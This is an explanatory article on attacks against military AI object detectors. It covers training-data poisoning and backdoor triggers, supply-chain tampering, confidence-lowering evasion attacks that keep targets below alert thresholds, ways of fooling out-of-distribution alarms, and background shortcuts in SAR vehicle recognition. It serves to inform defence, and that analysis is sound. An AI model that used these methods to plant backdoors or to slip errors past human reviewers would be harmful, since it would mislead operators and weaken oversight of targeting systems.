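# Attacks on military AI detectors: poisoned training data, compromised software and misplaced confidence

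## How a trained detector works and where an attacker can interfere

A detector is a machine-learning model trained to locate objects in sensor data and assign each one a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces run detectors on drone video, satellite images, infrared footage and radar returns to find vehicles, aircraft and people. Ukraine's defence ministry says that models trained on Ukrainian battlefield footage analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

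A detector learns what a tank looks like from labelled examples rather than from a written description. An adversary who cannot get near the weapon may still be able to tamper with those examples, the software that processes them, or the scene in front of the camera.

### Training

People first label the training images by drawing a box around each object and entering its class, such as "tank" or "truck". The model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model an image, compares the model's boxes and classes with the human labels, and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the disagreement. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process across the whole dataset many times.

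*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that this procedure cannot separate the patterns developers want from the ones they don't. If tanks in the training images always stand on sand, the parameters will come to reflect that sand predicts "tank". A feature that gives the right answer in the training data without being part of the object is called a shortcut. A backdoor is much like a shortcut, except that someone creates it on purpose rather than by accident.

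### Boxes, classes and scores

For each image, a detector returns a list of predictions, each with a class, a box and a confidence score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the two common designs in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. Both produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects, and many of the boxes overlap, so a filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group and drops the rest.

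The system then applies a threshold to the remaining boxes. If the operators set it at 0.5, the system raises an alert for every box that scores at least 0.5 and shows nothing for the others. A lower threshold misses fewer real targets but produces more false alarms. With the threshold at 0.5, an attacker can keep a tank off the screen by lowering its score from 0.55 to 0.45, without making it look like anything else.

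The score itself starts as a raw output, one number per class, with no fixed scale. In many models a formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw output for class $i$ and $p_i$ is its score. For example, a model with three classes, tank, truck and bus, might produce raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for an object. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives scores of about 0.94 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.02 for bus, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

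Subtracting 10 from every output, which gives −6, −9 and −10, leaves the scores unchanged, because softmax keeps only the differences between the classes and discards how strongly the image matched any of them. If this model is shown a combine harvester, it must still divide a total of 1 among tank, truck and bus. A score of 0.94 for "tank" then means only that the harvester resembled a tank much more than it resembled a truck or a bus. Many detectors add a "background" class for regions with no object in them, which helps, but the model learns that class too from whatever its training images happened to contain.

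Lohn describes a common image classifier that scored a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University, as 85.8% "castle", with "palace" and "monastery" far behind. The classifier had no class for schools or universities, and Lohn calls "castle" a good guess. After changes to the pixels that a person would struggle to notice, it scored the building as 99.9% "triceratops".

*BadDet+*, a study of backdoors in detectors (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), notes that Faster R-CNN uses softmax, while YOLO, FCOS and DINO treat each class's output separately. The usual formula for separate outputs is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns 4, 1 and 0 into 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50. A model that uses it can give an unfamiliar object a low score for every class, but isn't guaranteed to. Neither formula ensures that detections scored 0.94 are correct 94 times in 100. Developers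 have to measure that match between scores and results, called calibration, separately.

### From the battlefield to the drone

A detector's supply chain consists of the outside datasets, pretrained models and software packages that its developers use to build it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (NCSC, 2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries, also includes hardware and third-party services. The Ukrainian programme illustrates most of the stages in building such a system, though it is not known to have been a victim of an attack on its supply chain.

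Soldiers and their drones collect the data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, describes visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, including Shahed-type drones, that service members gathered. The enemy can interfere at this stage because it controls the vehicles being recorded. Lohn describes poisoning a model by "creating false precedent". In his example, an attacker circulates harmless code resembling a piece of malware, so that an antivirus model learns to treat code of that kind as safe. An army could do something similar, without breaking into any computer, by displaying a misleading marking on its vehicles for months in full view of hostile cameras. This is an extrapolation from the antivirus example, not a reported event.

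Next, people annotate the footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames. An insider or intruder with write access to this data could change images or labels, and nobody will check 5 million frames one by one. Checksums are only a partial remedy because, as New Zealand's NCSC explains, they confirm that a copy matches what the source published but cannot reveal changes made before publication. In the same guidance, the NCSC says that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no victim.

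Outside developers then train on the data. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the Brave1 Dataroom, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (Hubina, 2026). On Avengers Labs, companies work in a sandbox and can neither download the raw footage nor open the entire archive, according to *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, a Fakti.bg article relaying The New York Times. This keeps the footage from leaking, but it probably also makes companies dependent on the platform's own checks, because they can't inspect the whole archive themselves. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence advertises continuous updates to the data in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*. These updates keep a model current but also give an attacker more than one opportunity to insert poisoned data.

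Developers usually take a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large public dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own smaller dataset. If someone has planted hidden behaviour (a backdoor) in the pretrained model, it can persist in the fine-tuned one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, notes that one compromised encoder (the part that turns an image into features) can pass its backdoor to every task that developers build on it. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor.

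The file that holds a pretrained model can itself be dangerous, because some formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the nullifAI incident, in which malicious model files appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face. A safer format, SafeTensors, blocks such hidden code, but a model stored in it can still have a backdoor in its learned weights.

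Training also needs computers and software. A developer who rents the computers or hires a contractor to do the training gives someone else the chance to alter the training procedure or the finished weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an attacker who edits the weights has fine control over the model, whereas a data poisoner influences it only indirectly and may leave traces in its internal representations. A detector also depends on dozens of open-source libraries. An attacker who slips code into one of them, or publishes a malicious package under a nearly identical name, can steal passwords or take over the machine regardless of what the model detects.

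Once developers have checked a model's accuracy, they can integrate it into a drone's control system. An attacker can then interfere mainly by altering the scene with paint, netting, printed patterns or decoys. More exotic attacks are also possible, such as flipping individual bits in the memory that stores the weights. At this stage, according to Lohn, other sensors and human operators can catch a strange answer from the model. Most AI-equipped drones in the war still need a person to confirm the target, according to reporting relayed by Fakti.bg.

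### Poisoning and evasion

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen, in a taxonomy that much of the field uses. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker adds or alters training data or changes the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, which happens after deployment, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself, as in the triceratops example.

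*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, illustrates the military worry about evasion with hypothetical cases in which a model mistakes a bomb for a rock, an enemy fighter for a bird, and friendly vehicles for hostile ones. Alhajjar's better argument is that armies most want to send machines into contested ground, where the enemy has the most control over what the machines' sensors pick up.

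Poisoning can aim at different results. Some attacks simply make the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually expose them. Others change the answer for a handful of chosen inputs. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, the trigger being a pattern, object or phrase that the attacker chose in advance. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to get the trigger into the training set and, perhaps years later, in front of the sensor. (Tampering with the training code can replace the first of those.)

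### How a backdoor forms

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 tank pictures, an attacker adds a small orange square to 100 and changes their labels to "truck". The model learns to predict "tank" from turrets and tracks, which doesn't match the labels on the altered pictures, so the loss on those pictures is high. The square distinguishes them from the rest, and adjusting the model's parameters to associate it with "truck" lowers the loss. Because the square never appears with another label, no other picture counteracts this adjustment. The model learns the normal associations plus this one, which has no effect on pictures without the square.

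That is wrong-label poisoning, often called "dirty-label" in the literature. A reviewer who opened one of the 100 pictures would see a tank labelled as a truck. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The square appears only on real trucks labelled "truck", so a reviewer would find no labelling mistake. The attack also suits an adversary who can supply images but can't control how others label them.

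A truck's own features already predict "truck", so the square adds little and the model may hardly learn it. Many clean-label attacks therefore subtly distort the poisoned images to make their natural features less useful to the model and the trigger more useful. NIST wrote in 2025 that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than wrong-label ones. That gap is closing. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label trigger that comes from a fixed formula, requires no optimisation or access to the victim's data, and remains highly effective with few poisoned samples.

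The first demonstrations date from 2017. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to images that carried the patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition without any knowledge of the model or its training data. They added about 50 poisoned samples to a set of around 600,000, and more than 90% of attempts with the trigger succeeded. They argued that a single insider on the data team could slip in that many samples. They also used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as a trigger, and the system recognised different people wearing them as the same target person.

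Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, survey what researchers have built since. Triggers now include faint overlays, planted reflections and slight warps of the whole image. Some attacks generate a different trigger for each picture, which undermines defences that search for one repeated pattern. Against detectors, researchers have used T-shirts, Post-it notes and exercise balls to make objects vanish, change class or appear where there is nothing. Wang and colleagues describe an attack named Detector Collapse, in which a single trigger anywhere in the picture disturbs detection across the entire scene. Physical triggers are less dependable than digital ones, however. Abbasi and colleagues note that placement, viewing angle and image quality all affect them.

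### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report such attacks with one number, the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. For a classifier $f$, a trigger that turns image $x$ into $T(x)$, and a target label $y_t$, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_t\right]$$

A backdoor is dangerous when its attack success rate is high and the model's accuracy on clean data, without the trigger, stays close to that of an untampered model. The success rate means little on its own, because a broken model that answers "truck" to every picture has a rate of 100% for the target "truck" but would fail the first acceptance test. The usual measure of a detector's clean performance is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes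 fit.

Another complication is that detectors can report the same object twice. Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet, an earlier attack that relabels objects carrying the trigger, and their own BadDet+, which also changes the training procedure. They measured the attack success rate and how often the detector still found the triggered object under its true class. The results below are for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

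| Detector (clean mAP without backdoor) | Attack | Clean mAP with backdoor | Attack success rate | True class still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (39.2) | BadDet | 36.1 | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| FCOS (39.2) | BadDet+ | 38.2 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (37.0) | BadDet | 35.0 | 99.5% | 44.7% |
| Faster R-CNN (37.0) | BadDet+ | 36.2 | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO (50.4) | BadDet | 46.1 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
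| DINO (50.4) | BadDet+ | 44.7 | 97.3% | 1.5% |

BadDet and BadDet+ have similar attack success rates, but that metric doesn't show whether the detector still reports the correct class as well. With BadDet on FCOS, three quarters of the triggered objects kept a correctly labelled box alongside the wrong one, and an operator would have seen both. Only BadDet+ made the correct label disappear, and it requires control over training. Dunnett and colleagues also raised the share of poisoned images in the older attacks, still found failures, and conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to backdoor a detector. Chen's 50 samples, which fooled a face classifier, are therefore weak evidence of what 50 samples would do to a vehicle detector.

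DINO's score on clean images fell by almost six points under BadDet+, to 44.7. Anyone with the untampered model for comparison could see the drop, but a buyer who receives only the backdoored model has no particular reason to object to that score. Clean images may still reveal the backdoor in other ways. Wang and colleagues tested 288 detectors, including backdoored ones only if they performed well on clean images, and examined the mix of classes among the raw predictions before filtering. In backdoored models, that mix had drifted from the class frequencies of the training data, even with no trigger in view. The drift separated tampered from clean models with 97% accuracy on average, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the cut-off that worked best on those same models.

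## A US Air Force targeting test that was confidently wrong

A detector can fail just as badly without tampering. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. It was "confidently wrong", having put its chance of being right at 90%.

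No attacker was involved, and Simpson blamed the training data. The evidence is thin because it comes from an official's remark rather than a published test. Defense One's account doesn't include the number of images, the type of model or how the 90% figure was reached. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show how much each contributed. Later retellings have made the evidence sound stronger than it is. For example, Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described an experimental program in a test.

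The size of the drop is believable, though. Air Force Times also cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

The change of angle alone could have caused much of the failure. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that models trained on ground-level pictures learn to recognise objects by features on their sides, such as a car's wheels, which a camera directly overhead can't see. The problem is the mismatch between training and use, not the overhead view itself. On the drone images in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), detectors consistently did better with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted at 30°.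 Armies can't always fix the mismatch by collecting more pictures because, as Defense One points out, Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians.

### Measuring the gap

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $q$, the share of correct detections among those scored $q$ is itself $q$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = q) = q$$

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use a version for detectors. They sort the detections into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

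$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \pi_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{s}_b$ is the bin's average score and $\pi_b$ is the share that are correct. Suppose a detector reports 100 objects. It scores 60 of them at 0.9, and 54 of those are correct, so that bin has no gap. It scores the other 40 at 0.6, but only 12 are correct. That is a share of 0.3, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

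If Simpson's recogniser scored every detection at about 0.90, they all fall into one bin and the ECE is |0.90 − 0.25| = 0.65. If the scores varied and 0.90 was their average, the ECE could be higher than 0.65 but not lower, because the formula uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. For comparison, Beemelmanns and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.086 for a camera-based driving detector before any correction.

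A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If the recogniser had scored every detection at 0.25, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped its operators separate good detections from bad ones. ECE also ignores missed objects, because a missile that the recogniser doesn't box gets no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) makes the more general point that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is nothing to calibrate there. An operator therefore can't tell from an empty patch of the screen how likely it is that the area is clear.

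### Why networks stay confident on unfamiliar images

A classifier's usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.06 at a score of 0.94 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training keeps pushing the score up long after the answer is right. Images outside the training set have no label and don't contribute to the loss, so training doesn't penalize high scores on them.

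In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that networks made high-confidence predictions for images that people could not recognise as anything. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf cite that result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) and prove that something like it is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks, which are very common.

A ReLU network is built from weighted sums and a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a straight-line function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, which for an image means making every pixel brighter. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From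 then on the raw output for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the rest at a constant rate, and softmax, which depends only on the differences between raw outputs, sends its score towards 1. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in that region, and it holds for almost every starting input.

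Suppose the raw output is $\alpha$ for "tank" and $0.5\alpha + 1$ for "truck". At $\alpha = 1$, "truck" scores slightly higher than "tank", which scores 0.38. The "tank" score rises to 0.73 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.98 at 10 and 0.9999 at 20, even though the picture has not become more like a tank. The same algebra applies to detectors that score each class separately with a sigmoid, except that each score approaches either 0 or 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

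Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly cover images, because real pixels have a maximum brightness. They therefore tested it by scaling up random noise until each network gave it 99.9% confidence, then cutting the pixels back to the valid range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting noise images still got more than 95% confidence.

An overhead view of a missile is much closer to the training data than noise is, so another of their experiments is more relevant to Simpson's case. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average top score of 0.95 on new pictures of those classes and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. An operator who trusted any score above 0.75 would have accepted many house numbers as animals or vehicles.

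### Errors that skip the reviewer

Many plans for human oversight send only low-confidence cases to a person. A unit might, for example, review every detection scored below 0.8 and pass the rest straight to the targeting queue. If a recogniser like Simpson's scored 1,000 detections at 0.9, the unit would review none of them, and about 750 would be wrong.

An adversary can exploit this without touching the model or its training data, by finding conditions that the training images didn't cover and putting its vehicles or decoys in them. New paint or a different parking angle might be enough. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, US Army engineers Yu and Chopra degraded a vehicle classifier's performance by changing the appearance of plastic scale models. The adversary gains most when the model gives its errors high confidence scores, because nobody checks those detections.

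Adding a person doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also rely on the system's confidence score. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reviews user studies in which people relied more on an AI system when it reported high confidence. In one study, a few confident mistakes damaged both users' trust and their performance.

### Attacks on the score itself

Obadinma and colleagues developed an attack that changes only a model's confidence, whereas most evasion attacks try to change its answer. The attack makes small alterations to an image, checks the model's output, and keeps each alteration that moves the confidence score in the desired direction without changing the label. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

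The researchers tested the attack on an image classifier that was right 88% of the time across 100 classes. Lowering its confidence scores cut the average from 0.92 to 0.47 and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.54, using about 74 queries to the model per image. A stronger variant raises the score of wrong answers and lowers the score of right ones. For a model with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the ECE under this variant can reach at most $1 - q/K$, which is 0.99 here. In practice, it reached 0.61 on this classifier and 0.42 on a German traffic sign classifier, where it had started at 0.02. Accuracy did not change in these tests, so checking accuracy alone would not have detected the attack.

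The attack needed fewer queries to lower confidence than to raise it. For images scored at about 90%, it took 8.5 queries on average to subtract ten points and 36.5 to add ten. That suits an army that wants to keep its tanks below the alert threshold. Raising scores did less harm in these experiments because the classifiers were nearly always right, but it would do more harm with a model that is usually wrong.

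The version of the attack that raises confidence was also hard to detect. One detection method, SpectralDefense, perfectly separated clean images from those altered by the ordinary version, with an AUROC of 1.00. For the version that raises confidence, its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance (0.5).

These results come from laboratory tests on classifiers, in which the attacker could edit pixels and query the model at will. An army facing a hostile drone can usually do neither. It might develop the attack on its own model and hope it also works on the drone's, but when Obadinma and colleagues transferred an attack between two different designs, the second model's ECE rose only from 0.05 to 0.10.

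Someone in the supply chain has easier ways to manipulate a model's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by Zeng and others (2023) that creates a zone of high confidence around a chosen unfamiliar input. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates that whoever trains a model can also make it report low confidence in a chosen region of inputs while its accuracy stays high. The proposed safeguard is a cryptographic audit that lets an outsider verify the calibration error without seeing the model. This could catch a dishonest supplier if the audit data include that region.

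### Recalibrating the scores

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number, $T$, before softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the scores best fit labelled images kept out of training. In the earlier example of tank, truck and bus, $T = 2$ would change the scores from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the classes never changes, so the method can make a wrong answer less confident but can't correct it. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also still applies, because with a fixed $T$ the confidence still approaches 1, only more slowly.

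The bigger problem for Simpson's recogniser is that a value of $T$ fitted to oblique views contains no information about overhead ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mismatch on their driving detector by fitting several corrections on normal images and testing them on images with artificial corruptions such as altered brightness.

| Correction (camera-based detector) | ECE, normal images | ECE, corrupted images |
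|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Temperature scaling, one $T$ for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Temperature scaling, one $T$ per class | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Isotonic regression, per class, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the success rate that developers observed for scores of that size. The last row adds a measure of familiarity, which is how much each object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. Isotonic regression still removed more than 40% of the error once the images changed, although Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary recalibration then ends up close to the uncorrected model. Their description does fit temperature scaling with a single $T$. The familiarity adjustment, their own contribution, added little to isotonic regression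 on the corrupted images. It helped more when they fitted the corrections in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where it lowered the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

Recalibration can have side effects too. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of detectors that spot drones, temperature scaling slightly worsened the ECE of an already well-calibrated model, from 0.051 to 0.058. It also made tracking worse, because the scores changed but the tracker kept its old threshold of 0.3. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding people in infrared drone footage, notes that developers must redo this kind of correction whenever the threshold or the operating conditions change. Doing so requires labelled images from the new conditions, which an army won't have when it first meets a new camouflage pattern. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors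 in unfamiliar settings, describes recalibration without such images as difficult.

Temperature scaling did not protect the classifier against deliberate attack. It reduced expected calibration error on clean images from 0.052 to 0.034, but the strongest attack by Obadinma and colleagues raised the error to 0.643, slightly worse than the uncorrected model's 0.606. Their defence limited the error to 0.218 by raising low confidence scores. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right, so an attacker will mostly push its scores down. Raising low scores would worsen the calibration of a recogniser that is right a quarter of the time.

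### Second opinions and alarms

An ensemble trains several models separately and combines their answers, in the hope that they will disagree on strange inputs. Early evidence supported this approach. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts a large 2019 study by Ovadia and others, in which ensembles stayed calibrated as the data changed and recalibrated single models did not. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) adds newer support from medicine. Blurring brain scans raised the disagreement among three models by about 31% but barely changed a single model's confidence.

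These methods have worked less well on object detectors. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six copies of their camera-based detector and got an ECE of 9.1%, no better than the 8.6% of a single uncorrected model, and accuracy was lower. Boxes from different models have to be matched to the same object before they are merged, and in crowded scenes the merging step combined boxes from neighbouring objects. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested a less demanding substitute that runs one detector many times with random parts switched off. They used three detectors, including YOLOv8x and Faster R-CNN, on pictures ranging from bad-weather scenes to cartoons and tattoos. Accuracy fell steeply as the pictures grew stranger, but the measured uncertainty rose only slightly.

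Copies trained on the same oblique views may also make the same mistakes. Combining different models helps somewhat against an attacker. When Obadinma and colleagues aimed their confidence-lowering attack at one model in a pair of different models, the pair's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.57 for the attacked model alone.

Another approach is to add a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs, so that a strange image goes to a person whatever its score. Hein and colleagues did something similar by training networks to give low scores to noise. The network trained on animals and vehicles then gave house numbers an average top score of 0.26 instead of 0.80. On pictures of other everyday objects and animals, however, the average stayed at 0.76. The training failed on images that resembled the original classes, as an unfamiliar vehicle or a good decoy probably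 would.

The alarms can also be attacked. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that even the best are highly vulnerable to small changes that make a strange image register as familiar. Their alternative makes many noisy copies of each image and measures how much the familiarity score varies among them, since it tends to vary more for strange images. In tests on image classifiers under attack, it beat earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. They attribute part of this robustness to calculations that give an attacker no gradient, which would show directly which pixel changes help. That argument deserves some suspicion, because *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that attackers can use approximations to get around such obstacles,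 and that alarms that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work.

A cruder safeguard is for people to check a random sample of detections, including the confident ones. If a recogniser is right 25% of the time, the chance that at least nine of ten randomly chosen detections are correct is about 3 in 100,000, so a sample of ten would almost certainly have exposed a failure like the one Simpson described. The checkers need an independent way to know what was really there, and the method works only when errors are common. If a backdoor corrupted one detection in 1,000, a sample of ten would miss it 99% of the time.

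## Radar target recognition that relies on the background

Checking a sample of detections can show that a recogniser is often wrong, but not that it is right for the wrong reason. The best-documented case is in radar, where researchers have known since 2004 that models can score well on the standard set of military vehicle images by relying on the ground the vehicles stood on.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A small antenna sends out pulses as it moves along a flight path, and a computer combines the echoes as if one long antenna had received them. This produces a sharp picture from several kilometres away, which would normally need an enormous antenna. Each pixel records how strongly a small patch of ground or metal reflected the pulses. A vehicle's edges and corners show up as bright points, with a dark shadow behind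 them where the vehicle blocked the radar.

Radar engineers call the ground around a target "clutter". It looks grainy because echoes from the many small objects within each pixel randomly strengthen or cancel each other, an effect known as speckle. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only experienced observers can pick out the subtle differences between such images, which makes automatic recognition attractive.

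### The MSTAR collection

Most published work on recognising vehicles in SAR images uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA produced in the 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) calls it the most popular dataset in the field. Its ten classes include T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is a small cut-out with one vehicle near the centre, so a model has to name the vehicle but doesn't have to find it.

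In the standard test, developers train a model on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% of the test images right.

The weakness lies in how the collectors photographed the vehicles. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that all the images of a class show the same scene from different angles, so each type of vehicle has its own patch of ground. The patches are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. They compared the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground and found that the ratio differed between classes but was similar in the training and test images of the same class. A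 model can thus learn to associate relatively bright grass with bulldozers, for example.

### Classifying vehicles with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. He cropped the MSTAR images to 128 × 128 pixels and set the central 96 × 96 to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested only on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A smaller network reached 39.9% with a frame 8 pixels wide.

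He repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, which its creators contrast with MSTAR's single grass field. All results in the table are for the same type of network. "New scenes" means the network was trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Outer ground blanked out | Guessing |
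|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network that can classify images from the ground alone won't necessarily use the ground when the vehicle is also in view. The 98.5% score on MSTAR with the outer ground blanked out shows that the vehicle and its immediate surroundings are also enough for a high score. Other experiments therefore tested models trained on whole images. Shaya reports that when Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter for one such classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Blanking out the vehicle instead was only slightly worse, at 27%. Some of the lost accuracy could come from the blank areas themselves, since the training images had none. Shaya also describes a more realistic test in which Geng and colleagues replaced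 the original ground with other ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

Li and colleagues put a number on the ground's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are the clutter (C), the target vehicle (T) and its shadow (S), and the result $v$ is the model's raw output for the correct class. They covered regions with faint noise in every combination and averaged how much uncovering the clutter raised that output:

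$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(CT)-v(T)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(CS)-v(S)\right] + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(CTS)-v(TS)\right]$$

Suppose uncovering the clutter raises the score by 4 when the vehicle and shadow are both covered, by 4 when only one of them is visible, and by 3 when both are visible. The clutter's Shapley value is then about 3.7. If the whole image scores 10 more than a fully covered one, the clutter accounts for 37% of that difference.

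The clutter's real share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks and exceeded the vehicle's in four. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter. In another network, the vehicle itself counted against the right answer for the four classes whose vehicles were dimmest relative to the ground.

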